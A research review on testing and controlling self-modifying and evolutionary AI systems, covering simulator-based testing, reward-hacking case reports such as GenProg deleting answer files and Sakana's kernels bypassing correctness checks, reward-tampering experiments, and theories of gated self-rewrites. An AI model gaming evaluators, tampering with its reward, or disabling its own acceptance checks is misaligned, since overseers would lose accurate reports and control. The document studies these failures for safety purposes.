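### Disagreement between simulators

Repeating a test in the same simulator cannot reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 replication by Borg and colleagues in two industrial car simulators as evidence that some failures come from the simulator rather than the driving system.

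One remedy is to favor failures that occur in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method called digital siblings, which runs a separate search in each simulator, reruns each search's tests in the other simulator, and merges the two maps, giving priority to tests with the same outcome in both. A failure that occurs in both simulators is less likely to be an artifact of one. But the method can hide a real failure if only one simulator models the cause, such as a sensor that works poorly in rain.

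SimFusion instead uses agreement between simulators to save time. It pairs an accurate simulator with one that was between 1.8 and 4 times as fast. The faster simulator has simpler physics and gives the driving system the positions of obstacles, so the system does not have to detect them. Before the search starts, SimFusion runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether both will produce the same pass or fail result. During the search, it runs a scenario in the faster simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the accurate one.

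The experiment covered two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Across 592 scenarios, the two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all the matching verdicts were passes, and a failure occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. Most of the mismatches were failures that occurred only in the more accurate simulator.

Four methods then used NSGA-II to search for failures: SimFusion, each of the two simulators alone, and the accurate simulator assisted by a surrogate model. Each method had six runs of 2.5 to 6 hours. The table gives the average number of failures per run that the accurate simulator confirmed.

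| Scenario | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also found more kinds of failure, covering 94%, 100% and 88% of the clusters, compared with 60%, 83% and 77% for the accurate simulator alone. Collecting the training data on Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six runs raised SimFusion's average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate method's 99.

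The source of this gain is less clear. SimFusion's lead over a version that chose simulators at random instead of using the classifier was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier with the improvement, but these figures imply that random mixing alone would provide about 70% of the gain over accurate-only testing. Speed doesn't explain all of the gain either, since SimFusion found more failures than the accurate simulator alone in the cut-in scenario despite running slightly fewer tests (305 against 320). One possible explanation is that the two simulators score scenarios differently, which could lead the search to scenarios it wouldn't reach with either simulator alone.

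SimFusion is more reliable when it reports a failure than when it reports a pass. The accurate simulator checks every reported failure, but a pass in the less accurate simulator may go unchecked. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of those passes, 20% in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the highway scenario turned out to be failures.

The accurate simulator also only approximates a real road. Both driving systems operate real research cars, but the experiment did not use those cars. Evidence from physical machines is thin. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of their evolved failures on a real robot arm, but they did not measure what share of all the failures would also occur there. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of self-driving simulations, notes that drones have behaved differently in real and simulated versions of the same tests. Without knowing what share of simulated failures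 would also occur in reality, a tester cannot use their number to estimate how many real failures to expect.

### Retraining on evolved failures

An agent that handles its old failures after retraining may have learned only those cases. Kang and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 random tests to check whether retraining helped more generally and whether it broke behavior that had worked before. For most of the testing methods, retraining on the failures they found made the agents more robust, and the methods designed for diversity gave the largest gains. A method that finds fewer but more varied failures can therefore provide better training data.

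The random tests are a fair sample but a small one for agents this reliable. At a failure rate of 1.1%, 1,000 tests contain about 11 failures, so halving the rate would change only five or six results. Failures found by another method make a harder test. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the different methods' failures rarely began from the same starting conditions, yet a monitor trained on one method's failures usually identified those of the others with over 95% accuracy. The failures evidently share features, so there is reason to expect some benefit beyond the training cases, although recognizing a dangerous situation is easier than driving out of it.

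Zhao and colleagues' robot-arm models provide more direct evidence, because training on evolved scenes also helped them in difficult scenes that were unfamiliar. New searches still found failures in the retrained digit classifier and language model described earlier, but a new search is a stricter test than a fixed set of unfamiliar cases.

Invalid tests can do more damage in training than in testing. People recognized a digit in 46 of the house-number images from DeepJanus, but about 42 of those images no longer showed a five. A developer who added those 42 or so to the training data, still labeled as fives, would teach the classifier to make mistakes.

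## Case reports and records from systems in use

Much of the evidence about reward hacking comes from case reports, in which researchers or companies describe what happened in their own projects. A case report has no control group and usually no count of the projects where nothing went wrong. It can still reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

### Anecdotes from digital evolution

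Lehman, Clune and colleagues published what they believed was the first collection of such reports, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked members of digital-evolution mailing lists for stories of surprising results, received 90 and selected 32. The researchers involved in each story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some describe unexpectedly good designs, but many describe reward hacking.

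Karl Sims scored the falling creatures mentioned earlier on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and some somersaulted to travel farther. He then gave each creature time to settle before scoring began, so falling over no longer earned a high score.

Repairs of this kind can leave another loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Some scores rose nearly tenfold without any jumping.

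Other stories involve programs that change code and so are closer to self-modifying agents. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others in the population. The read-only storage that Shah and Kathrotia require would have prevented the deletion.

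In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and it achieved near-perfect scores almost at once. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero. This reward hacking exposed a bug in the simulator and led to early work on stress testing that used evolution to find bugs on purpose.

The collection also includes a report of digital organisms that behaved differently under test.

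These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the experiments they came from. The 90 submissions would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but only 0.09% of 100,000. The call for stories also attracted striking cases, and ordinary ones are seldom published. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to learn how common these surprises are.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The same kind of failure can occur in software with commercial value when a language model writes the candidates. In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels, then wrote faster versions and combined the best of them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025),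 Sakana claimed speeds as high as 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch.

Lange's team at Sakana had released the kernels with its report, so outsiders could check them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. By 24 February Sakana had admitted the fault and apologized. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), described a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

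For example, an evaluator might leave the correct answer in memory that a kernel can read. A kernel that returns this answer without computing anything would pass the test and finish almost instantly, so selection would favor it over every kernel that does the computation.

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. The size of the original claim helped expose the fault, and a kernel that exploited the evaluator for a 10% gain would have attracted much less attention.

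Part of the archive of about 30,000 kernels was still usable after the failure. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive as a baseline on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They did not rerun the kernels, so the comparison relied on Sakana's reported speedups.

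The case does not rule out that language models can write fast kernels. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their kernels, written entirely by coding agents, took one first place, one second and one third in a contest with 245 submissions.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models that saw only the task description could hack the evaluator in 323 of the tasks, or 16%. The share of ordinary runs in which an agent hacks the evaluator may differ.

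*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of attempts to optimize kernels and algorithms. The researchers also score the code on tasks hidden from the agent. If the agent's score rises only on the tasks it can see, the improvement is not real. Reward hacking also occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying agent mentioned earlier.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

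Google has used AlphaEvolve to change software and hardware that it depends on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, and Gemini models propose edits. Candidates can face increasingly difficult tests, so that weak ones drop out before the tests that need the most computation. The table lists the four uses in Google's computing systems that the paper describes.

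| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured gain | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for placing jobs on data-center machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulator, then recent workloads kept out of the search; measurements after deployment |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster on average; training time 1% shorter | Input sizes kept out of the search |
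| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure given | Verification of the circuit's function; review by chip designers |
| Compiled code for attention, a central operation in language models | Attention 32% faster; surrounding steps 15% faster | Random inputs during the search; human experts confirmed the final code for all inputs |

The rule for placing jobs is short enough to work through. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processors that the job would take and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

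−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 free processors and 32 GB has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 free processors and 128 GB has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125 and scores about −4.9. The first machine gets the job. Putting it on the second would use half the free processors but only an eighth of the memory, and later jobs might then fill the remaining processors and leave much of the memory idle.

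Google's engineers also limited the damage a bad rule could do. The scheduler applies the score only to machines it has already found able to run the job, so a poor rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Similarly, the rule for matrix multiplication determines how to divide the calculation without changing the mathematical operation. By contrast, Sakana's search wrote whole kernels, so correctness depended on the evaluator.

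The four changes differ in practical value. Google DeepMind (2025) said the job-placement rule had been in production for over a year. Google measured the 0.7% gain itself, and Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error. The 1% cut in training time is much smaller than the 23% kernel speedup because the kernel accounts for only part of training time, roughly 5% if both figures describe the same runs. Other design tools independently found the circuit improvement later in the process, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. The attention result was a demonstration, and the paper does not report that Google put the code into service.

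The matrix-multiplication rule also makes AlphaEvolve part of a self-improving loop, since Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's training. The loop is slow and still involves engineers, who choose the task and write the evaluation function. The 1% gain makes training faster but does not change how the system searches for the next improvement.

### Wider use in 2026

In May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, a Google database, it reduced the data written to storage for each request by 20%. Among outside users, Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%.

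Google DeepMind chose these examples to promote the system. The announcement does not report how many projects failed or what checks preceded deployment. It is therefore evidence that large gains are possible, but readers cannot use it to estimate how likely they are.

Successful projects can also require a lot of human work on the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only top-ranked programs that pass the correctness check return to the database, so later programs inherit any fault the check misses.

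Customers now have to do this work too. In July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that AlphaEvolve was available to all Google Cloud customers. Google Cloud tells them to write a scoring function, optimize against it and deploy the result in their own production systems. A customer with a weak scoring function could repeat Sakana's mistake without publishing the code that would let outsiders notice.

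Companies' public accounts of evolutionary stress testing are less detailed. Meta used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, and the valet-parking study described earlier tested an industrial system, though as an experiment rather than as part of routine testing. Neither example shows how many failures the search prevented after release.

### Reward tampering under controlled conditions

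Unlike a case report, a controlled experiment can show what makes a failure more or less likely. In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Nilsen (2021) tried such an experiment on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had distinguished two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*: changing the reward function itself and changing the information that the function receives.

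Nilsen used a small grid world for each kind. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns 1 point per step while a diamond is in the goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. Two switches reverse the signs of these rewards. If the agent flips the rock switch and pushes the diamond and all three rocks into the goal, it earns 4 points per step. A hidden safety score, which ignores the switches, gives the same arrangement 1 − 3 = −2. The best policy without tampering scores 93 over 100 steps, while tampering can score 300.

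In the other world, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, which dry out at random. Standing on one square makes every plant look watered. Tampering is easier than the real task here, whereas in Rocks and Diamonds it takes more skill.

Nilsen compared four algorithms, with ten runs of a million evaluations each. One was NEAT, a conventional method that evolves neural networks for high fitness. The others were novelty search, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition, a quality-diversity method in which policies compete with others that behave similarly. None of the four had access to the safety score.

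In Rocks and Diamonds, NEAT's populations lost their safe policies as fitness rose. Both quality-diversity methods kept a policy with the best possible safety score in all ten runs when the descriptors were the final positions of the diamond and rocks. These descriptors put an arrangement with only the diamond in the goal in a different part of the archive from one with the rocks there too, so a tampering policy can earn more points without replacing the safe one.

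The tomato world was harder for the three diversity methods. With descriptors for the number of plants watered and squares visited, the methods kept some policies that attempted the real task, but they did not reliably find good ones. Nilsen then tried general descriptors based only on the agent's moves. With these, no method kept a policy with a high safety score, and every policy in the final populations of novelty search with local competition tampered. Many different routes lead to the same square, so the policies in a population can make diverse moves even when all of them tamper.

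All four algorithms had the same worlds, mutation operators and number of evaluations, so the results are better evidence about the choice of algorithm than any of the case reports. But MAP-Elites could store up to 10,000 policies in Rocks and Diamonds, while NEAT had a population of 200, so part of MAP-Elites' advantage may come from having more room to keep old policies.

The larger difficulty is choosing a policy to use. Most policies that the quality-diversity methods kept were unsafe, and the ones with the highest fitness tampered. Nilsen could use the hidden score to identify the safe ones, but an engineer without such a score would need another way to recognize tampering. The experiment also supplied the opportunity to tamper, so it cannot show how often an agent in ordinary use would find one.

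## Theory of controlling systems that modify themselves

Nilsen's agents could tamper with their reward but not change their own code. A system that does change its code needs a rule for deciding which changes take effect. The strictest rule theorists have proposed requires a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement.

### Proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that applies this rule to all of its software. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal statement can refer to itself. It starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical u is the total reward expected over the rest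 of the machine's life.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof of one kind of theorem:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and continue searching).

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

This is a stricter condition than beating the current code. Suppose the current code would earn 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would earn 110. If further searching would lead to a different rewrite and a total of 120, the right-hand side is 120, so the theorem is false and true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for any rewrite the searcher would find later.

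A machine can prove that a change to itself is worthwhile in simple cases. It might prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to make the change. But any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, so a machine that requires proof before each change has to ignore some real improvements. A larger, practical obstacle is that the machine would need an accurate mathematical model of a neural network's surroundings to prove that retraining the network will earn more reward, and nobody has such a model for a system that deals with traffic or customers.

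The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among programs that generate proofs, and a program's share falls exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. In the theory, this slowdown is a constant factor because it does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem. A rewrite could speed up the searcher, but it would also need a proof.

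Schmidhuber argues that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. In practice, engineers often adopt unproved changes based on tests, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's rule for placing jobs.

Even a valid proof concerns only the utility function u defined in the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is "11". If the machine can prove that interfering with a sensor will produce that input more often than doing the intended job, the rule permits the interference. The program that deleted its evaluator's answer files could have met this proof requirement if u had been the test score. The machine also uses the current u to evaluate any correction to u, so it would usually have no proof that the correction is an improvement.

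The gate need not be permanent. Schmidhuber points out in *2006* (2007) that an optimal rewrite may destroy the proof searcher. This is no loss as measured by u, but the new code may no longer require proofs. If u is wrong, the machine can remove this safeguard for bad reasons.

### Tests under a total error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The Darwin Gödel Machine also does without proofs, but relies on benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues want to limit the chance that a system ever adopts a change that does not improve it. Testing each change at the usual 5% level does not achieve this. If a system proposes 100 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

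Their remedy is a total error budget, which they divide among the tests. One of their schedules, with a budget of 5%, allows test number k a false-acceptance rate of

αₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these rates add up to 5% however many tests the system runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5%. Candidates may depend on the results of earlier tests, provided that each test is valid given that history. The procedure has four steps:

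1. Freeze the current version, the candidate and the scoring rule.
2. Reserve the test's share of the budget before seeing any results. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share.
3. Run both versions on the same newly drawn tasks and record the difference in score on each.
4. Install the candidate only if the differences pass the test at level αₖ.

If scores run from 0 to 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives a lower limit for the true gain: the observed average minus √(2 ln(1/α)/n), where n is the number of pairs. The candidate passes if this limit is above zero. An observed gain of 0.02, such as two more tasks solved per hundred, therefore needs

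n = 2 ln(1/α)/0.02².

A single test at 5% needs about 15,000 pairs. Under the budget, the requirement rises with each test, though slowly.

| Test number | Allowed false-acceptance rate | Pairs needed for an observed gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 17,500 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 24,400 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 40,500 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 63,500 |

These numbers are for an observed gain. If the true gain is 0.02, the observed gain will be smaller than that about half the time. By a formula in the paper, a 95% chance of acceptance requires about 60,000 pairs at the 5% level and about 105,000 at the tenth test.

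A test that suits the data can need far fewer pairs. When a version either solves a task or fails it, only the tasks on which the two versions differ help show which is better. Suppose the candidate alone solves 6% of tasks and the current version alone solves 4%. An exact binomial test calculates the probability of a result at least this favorable to the candidate if each version were equally likely to win each of the differing tasks. It needs about 800 pairs at the 5% level and 3,000 at the tenth test.

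Both tests require the tester to fix the number of pairs in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look favorable raises the false-acceptance rate. Wu and colleagues also describe a test that allows repeated checks, which works like a series of bets on the candidate. The stake starts at 1, and each difference X multiplies it by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and about 3,300 at the stricter level used for the tenth test.

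### Errors avoided and improvements missed

Wu and colleagues compared the budget with simpler rules in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, in which a program adjusted a method of numerical integration. When the program adopted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks, it adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the budget, it adopted no harmful changes, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many paired evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, without a total budget, also prevented all harmful changes and took slightly fewer evaluations than the budget.

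In synthetic simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The separate 5% tests produced far fewer false acceptances than the 99.4% calculation would suggest, partly because a quick screening removed most useless candidates first. When the largest available gains were small, the budget also cut the number of useful changes accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3.

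In the paper's one real training run, an image classifier adopted a new checkpoint that raised its accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate had appeared 0.4 points better during development, but the system rejected it because the gain disappeared in 25,000 fresh comparisons. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to measure its long-run error rate.

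If the allowed error rate shrinks from test to test but the evidence per test does not grow, the system eventually stops improving. With at most 512 observations and a true gain of 0.10, the betting test accepted a candidate 29% of the time at the 5% level. At the tenth test under a similar schedule of shrinking error rates, it accepted a candidate only 5% of the time, and no valid test could have done so more than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that a system under limits of this kind will, with probability 1, accept only finitely many changes.

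Relaxing the standard can let small losses add up. Wu and colleagues cite Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) on updates to medical software, where a regulator might approve any update that is not much worse than the current version. If each update may lose one percentage point, ten updates can lose ten. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep.

The guarantee applies to the average score on a stated set of tasks, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. A coding agent that solves 2% more tasks but deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks could pass, because 15,000 comparisons would contain only one or two deletions. The guarantee also assumes that candidates cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. An agent could give itself a new budget by resetting the test counter to 1.

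### Reused data and unlimited capacity

Wu and colleagues' tests need a new random draw of tasks each time. Many systems instead score every change on the same validation set, a fixed collection of examples held back from training. Reusing this set favors changes that score well by luck. If 10,000 classifiers guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no examples, they average 50%, but the best will score about 56%.

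Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that can keep enlarging the set of models they choose from. They measure the capacity of a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. In their main example, the agent classifies a number by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials up to degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With 20 different training inputs, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model will classify new inputs correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever its score improves can reach degree 19 through steps that each look like progress.

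Learning theory offers a guarantee that, with enough examples, a learner will come close to the lowest error that any model in its set can achieve, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all models reachable under its modification rule has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version's set is not enough, because an agent that can move between infinitely many one-model sets, each with a VC dimension of 0, may be able to fit any labels.

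The same condition explains why validation gains can mislead. When capacity is limited, a large enough validation set gives accurate estimates for every reachable model, so chance does not inflate any model's score by much. No fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution when capacity is unlimited, and the agent may always reach a model that fits the validation set by chance.

Fresh data avoids this problem for any single frozen candidate, however complex, so the Statistical Gödel Machine needs no limit on capacity. But checking candidates on fresh data does not ensure that the agent will find a good one.

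For reused validation data, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. A change must reduce the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, and the new models must stay within a family of capacity at most K, which the designer fixes before looking at the validation data. τ is the required improvement, and ε is the largest likely gap between any model's validation error and its true error, roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for n examples and a failure probability of δ. The factor of 2 covers the case in which validation overstates the old model's error and understates the new model's. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest reachable error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

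If the constant omitted from the formula is 1, a capacity of 100 and an ε of 0.01 require about a million validation examples. A million examples used as fresh pairs would cover about 25 of the budgeted tests above, each for an observed gain of 0.02. Reuse therefore needs fewer examples only for a longer series of changes or a smaller capacity.

A useful limit on a real agent's capacity is also hard to find. Computers have finite memory, so the reachable set is always limited, but the set of all programs of up to one megabyte could have a VC dimension of about 8 million, which would require 80 billion examples under the same formula. Limits on separate parts of an agent, such as its tools and its memory, do not automatically limit the combination.

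Learning may still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often work far better than worst-case bounds predict. Their theorems assume independent examples from a distribution that never changes, whereas an agent's actions can affect what it sees next. The two gates protect the system only if the agent cannot weaken them. A further gate could guard them, but it would need protection as well, and the paper does not solve this regress.

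### Limits from computability theory

Computability theory studies which problems a program could solve with unlimited time and memory. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) applies it to an agent that can consult a resource A, such as a database or a teacher, and can rewrite every part of itself. If a program with access to A could carry out every step of the rewriting, then a fixed program with access to A could solve any yes-or-no problem that the whole process solves. The fixed program stores the agent as data, runs the current version, applies the rewrite it produces and continues. Self-revision alone therefore does not enable the agent to decide which programs that use A will eventually halt.

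This limit does not cap practical improvement. An agent can become faster and store more answers while staying within the class of problems that A makes solvable. New data or tools count as additions to A, so the limit does not apply to what an agent learns from them.

A second result in the paper, more directly relevant to control, concerns when an agent can stop consulting its teacher and still be right about every future input. In Lu's example, an unknown rule adds some of the last three binary digits of a number, and the teacher reports whether the sum is odd. The true rule uses the ones and twos digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told "even", "odd" and "odd". A rule that uses only the fours digit gives the same three answers but a different answer for 1. If the agent had asked about 1 instead of 6, the three answers would have determined the rule's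 output for every number.

The agent can tell it has finished only because it knows the form of the rule in advance. Lu proves that no general procedure can take arbitrary programs and produce a finite set of tests guaranteed to distinguish any that differ. For example, one program might always output 0, while another outputs 1 on input t if a certain computation halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. Running a conclusive set of tests on these two would show whether the computation ever halts, which no general procedure can decide.

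The two programs could also be an agent before and after an edit, so no automatic method can produce a conclusive test suite for every possible edit. Engineers can still prove that a particular edit is correct, or restrict edits to a form for which conclusive tests exist.

Lu assumes exact answers, deterministic programs, a teacher who is never wrong and a true rule that belongs to a known family. Many applications can tolerate a small error rate, which is much easier to establish than exact correctness. Lu ran simulations in which 99% of inputs came from a restricted group. Under a stopping rule that allowed up to 2% error, the teacher was dismissed in 91% of trials, and the error never exceeded that limit. Under a rule that required certainty, with the same mixture of inputs, the teacher was dismissed in only 5% of trials.

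### Creativity and control in open-ended search

The results so far apply only where there is a stated goal or a correct answer, and open-ended search has neither. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which such a search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which includes avoiding harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

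Biological evolution illustrates the gaps. Its explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people pursue substitutes such as food and sex. Hunger helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity. The gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is also wider when evolving intelligence than in ordinary machine learning. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes that intelligence will evolve has to guess which pressures might produce it.

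AI safety researchers usually treat such gaps as faults. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that some may be desirable, because much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, depends on doing more than reproducing. The analogy only weakly supports letting AI systems develop their own aims, because people judge evolution's results by values that evolution and culture gave them, and evolution on Earth is a single case. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves consider it plausible that a highly capable agent could pursue a trivial goal.

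*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) argues for building such systems. It calls a system open-ended for a given observer if the system's products are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that, however much the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static is not open-ended because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing new remains.

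Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI has to be open-ended because discovery depends on proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results. A fixed dataset seldom records that process. The existing open-ended systems they cite are narrow. AlphaGo, for instance, kept finding Go strategies that surprised experts and that people could then study. They also argue that safety and usefulness overlap, since a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand what it produces. But people can be harmed by things they understand. For example, a series of increasingly effective poisons could be both novel and learnable.

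*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost the same definition but reaches a more cautious conclusion. If later products are always harder to predict, a safety check on today's products becomes less informative as the search continues, so a safety certificate has to expire. The paper cites a report of an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. These cases illustrate the risks of long-running agents that can change themselves, although neither agent was searching for novelty.

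Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this claim with examples, not a proof, and it is probably too strong. A better sandbox, for instance, could make a system safer without slowing it down or narrowing its search. Their proposals are more persuasive and include limits on how much successive products may differ, monitors that need little computation and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, and safety tests that change with the system.

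The two papers disagree less than one would expect from their titles. Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside the development of open-ended systems, because the right safeguards may depend on a system's design, and they say that nobody should build a system without safeguards. Sheth and colleagues object to deploying systems without safeguards but do not call for broad limits on development. The papers still disagree about whether anyone can steer an open-ended search well enough for safeguards to work.

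Ecoffet and colleagues proposed several experiments on that question, though they did not run them:

- Stop an open-ended search partway, make several copies and continue each with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar things, the search is at least partly predictable.
- Write down an ideal objective exactly, then train a controller to choose the explicit incentives that best achieve it. This would test whether incentives can steer a search at all, leaving aside the difficulty of stating what people want.
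- Give MAP-Elites a list of desired cells and a list of forbidden ones. The task is to find excellent candidates for the desired cells without ever discovering a high-scoring candidate for a forbidden cell.
- Evolve agents in a simple simulator and test them in a more accurate one, which stands in for the real world. For POET, a researcher could simply change some of the physical constants.

The forbidden-cell benchmark is harder than Nilsen's experiment because finding a bad candidate counts as a failure, even if the archive also keeps good ones. If a system tests changes to itself on a real computer, evaluating a dangerous version even once may cause damage.

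## Experiments on how agents change as they modify themselves

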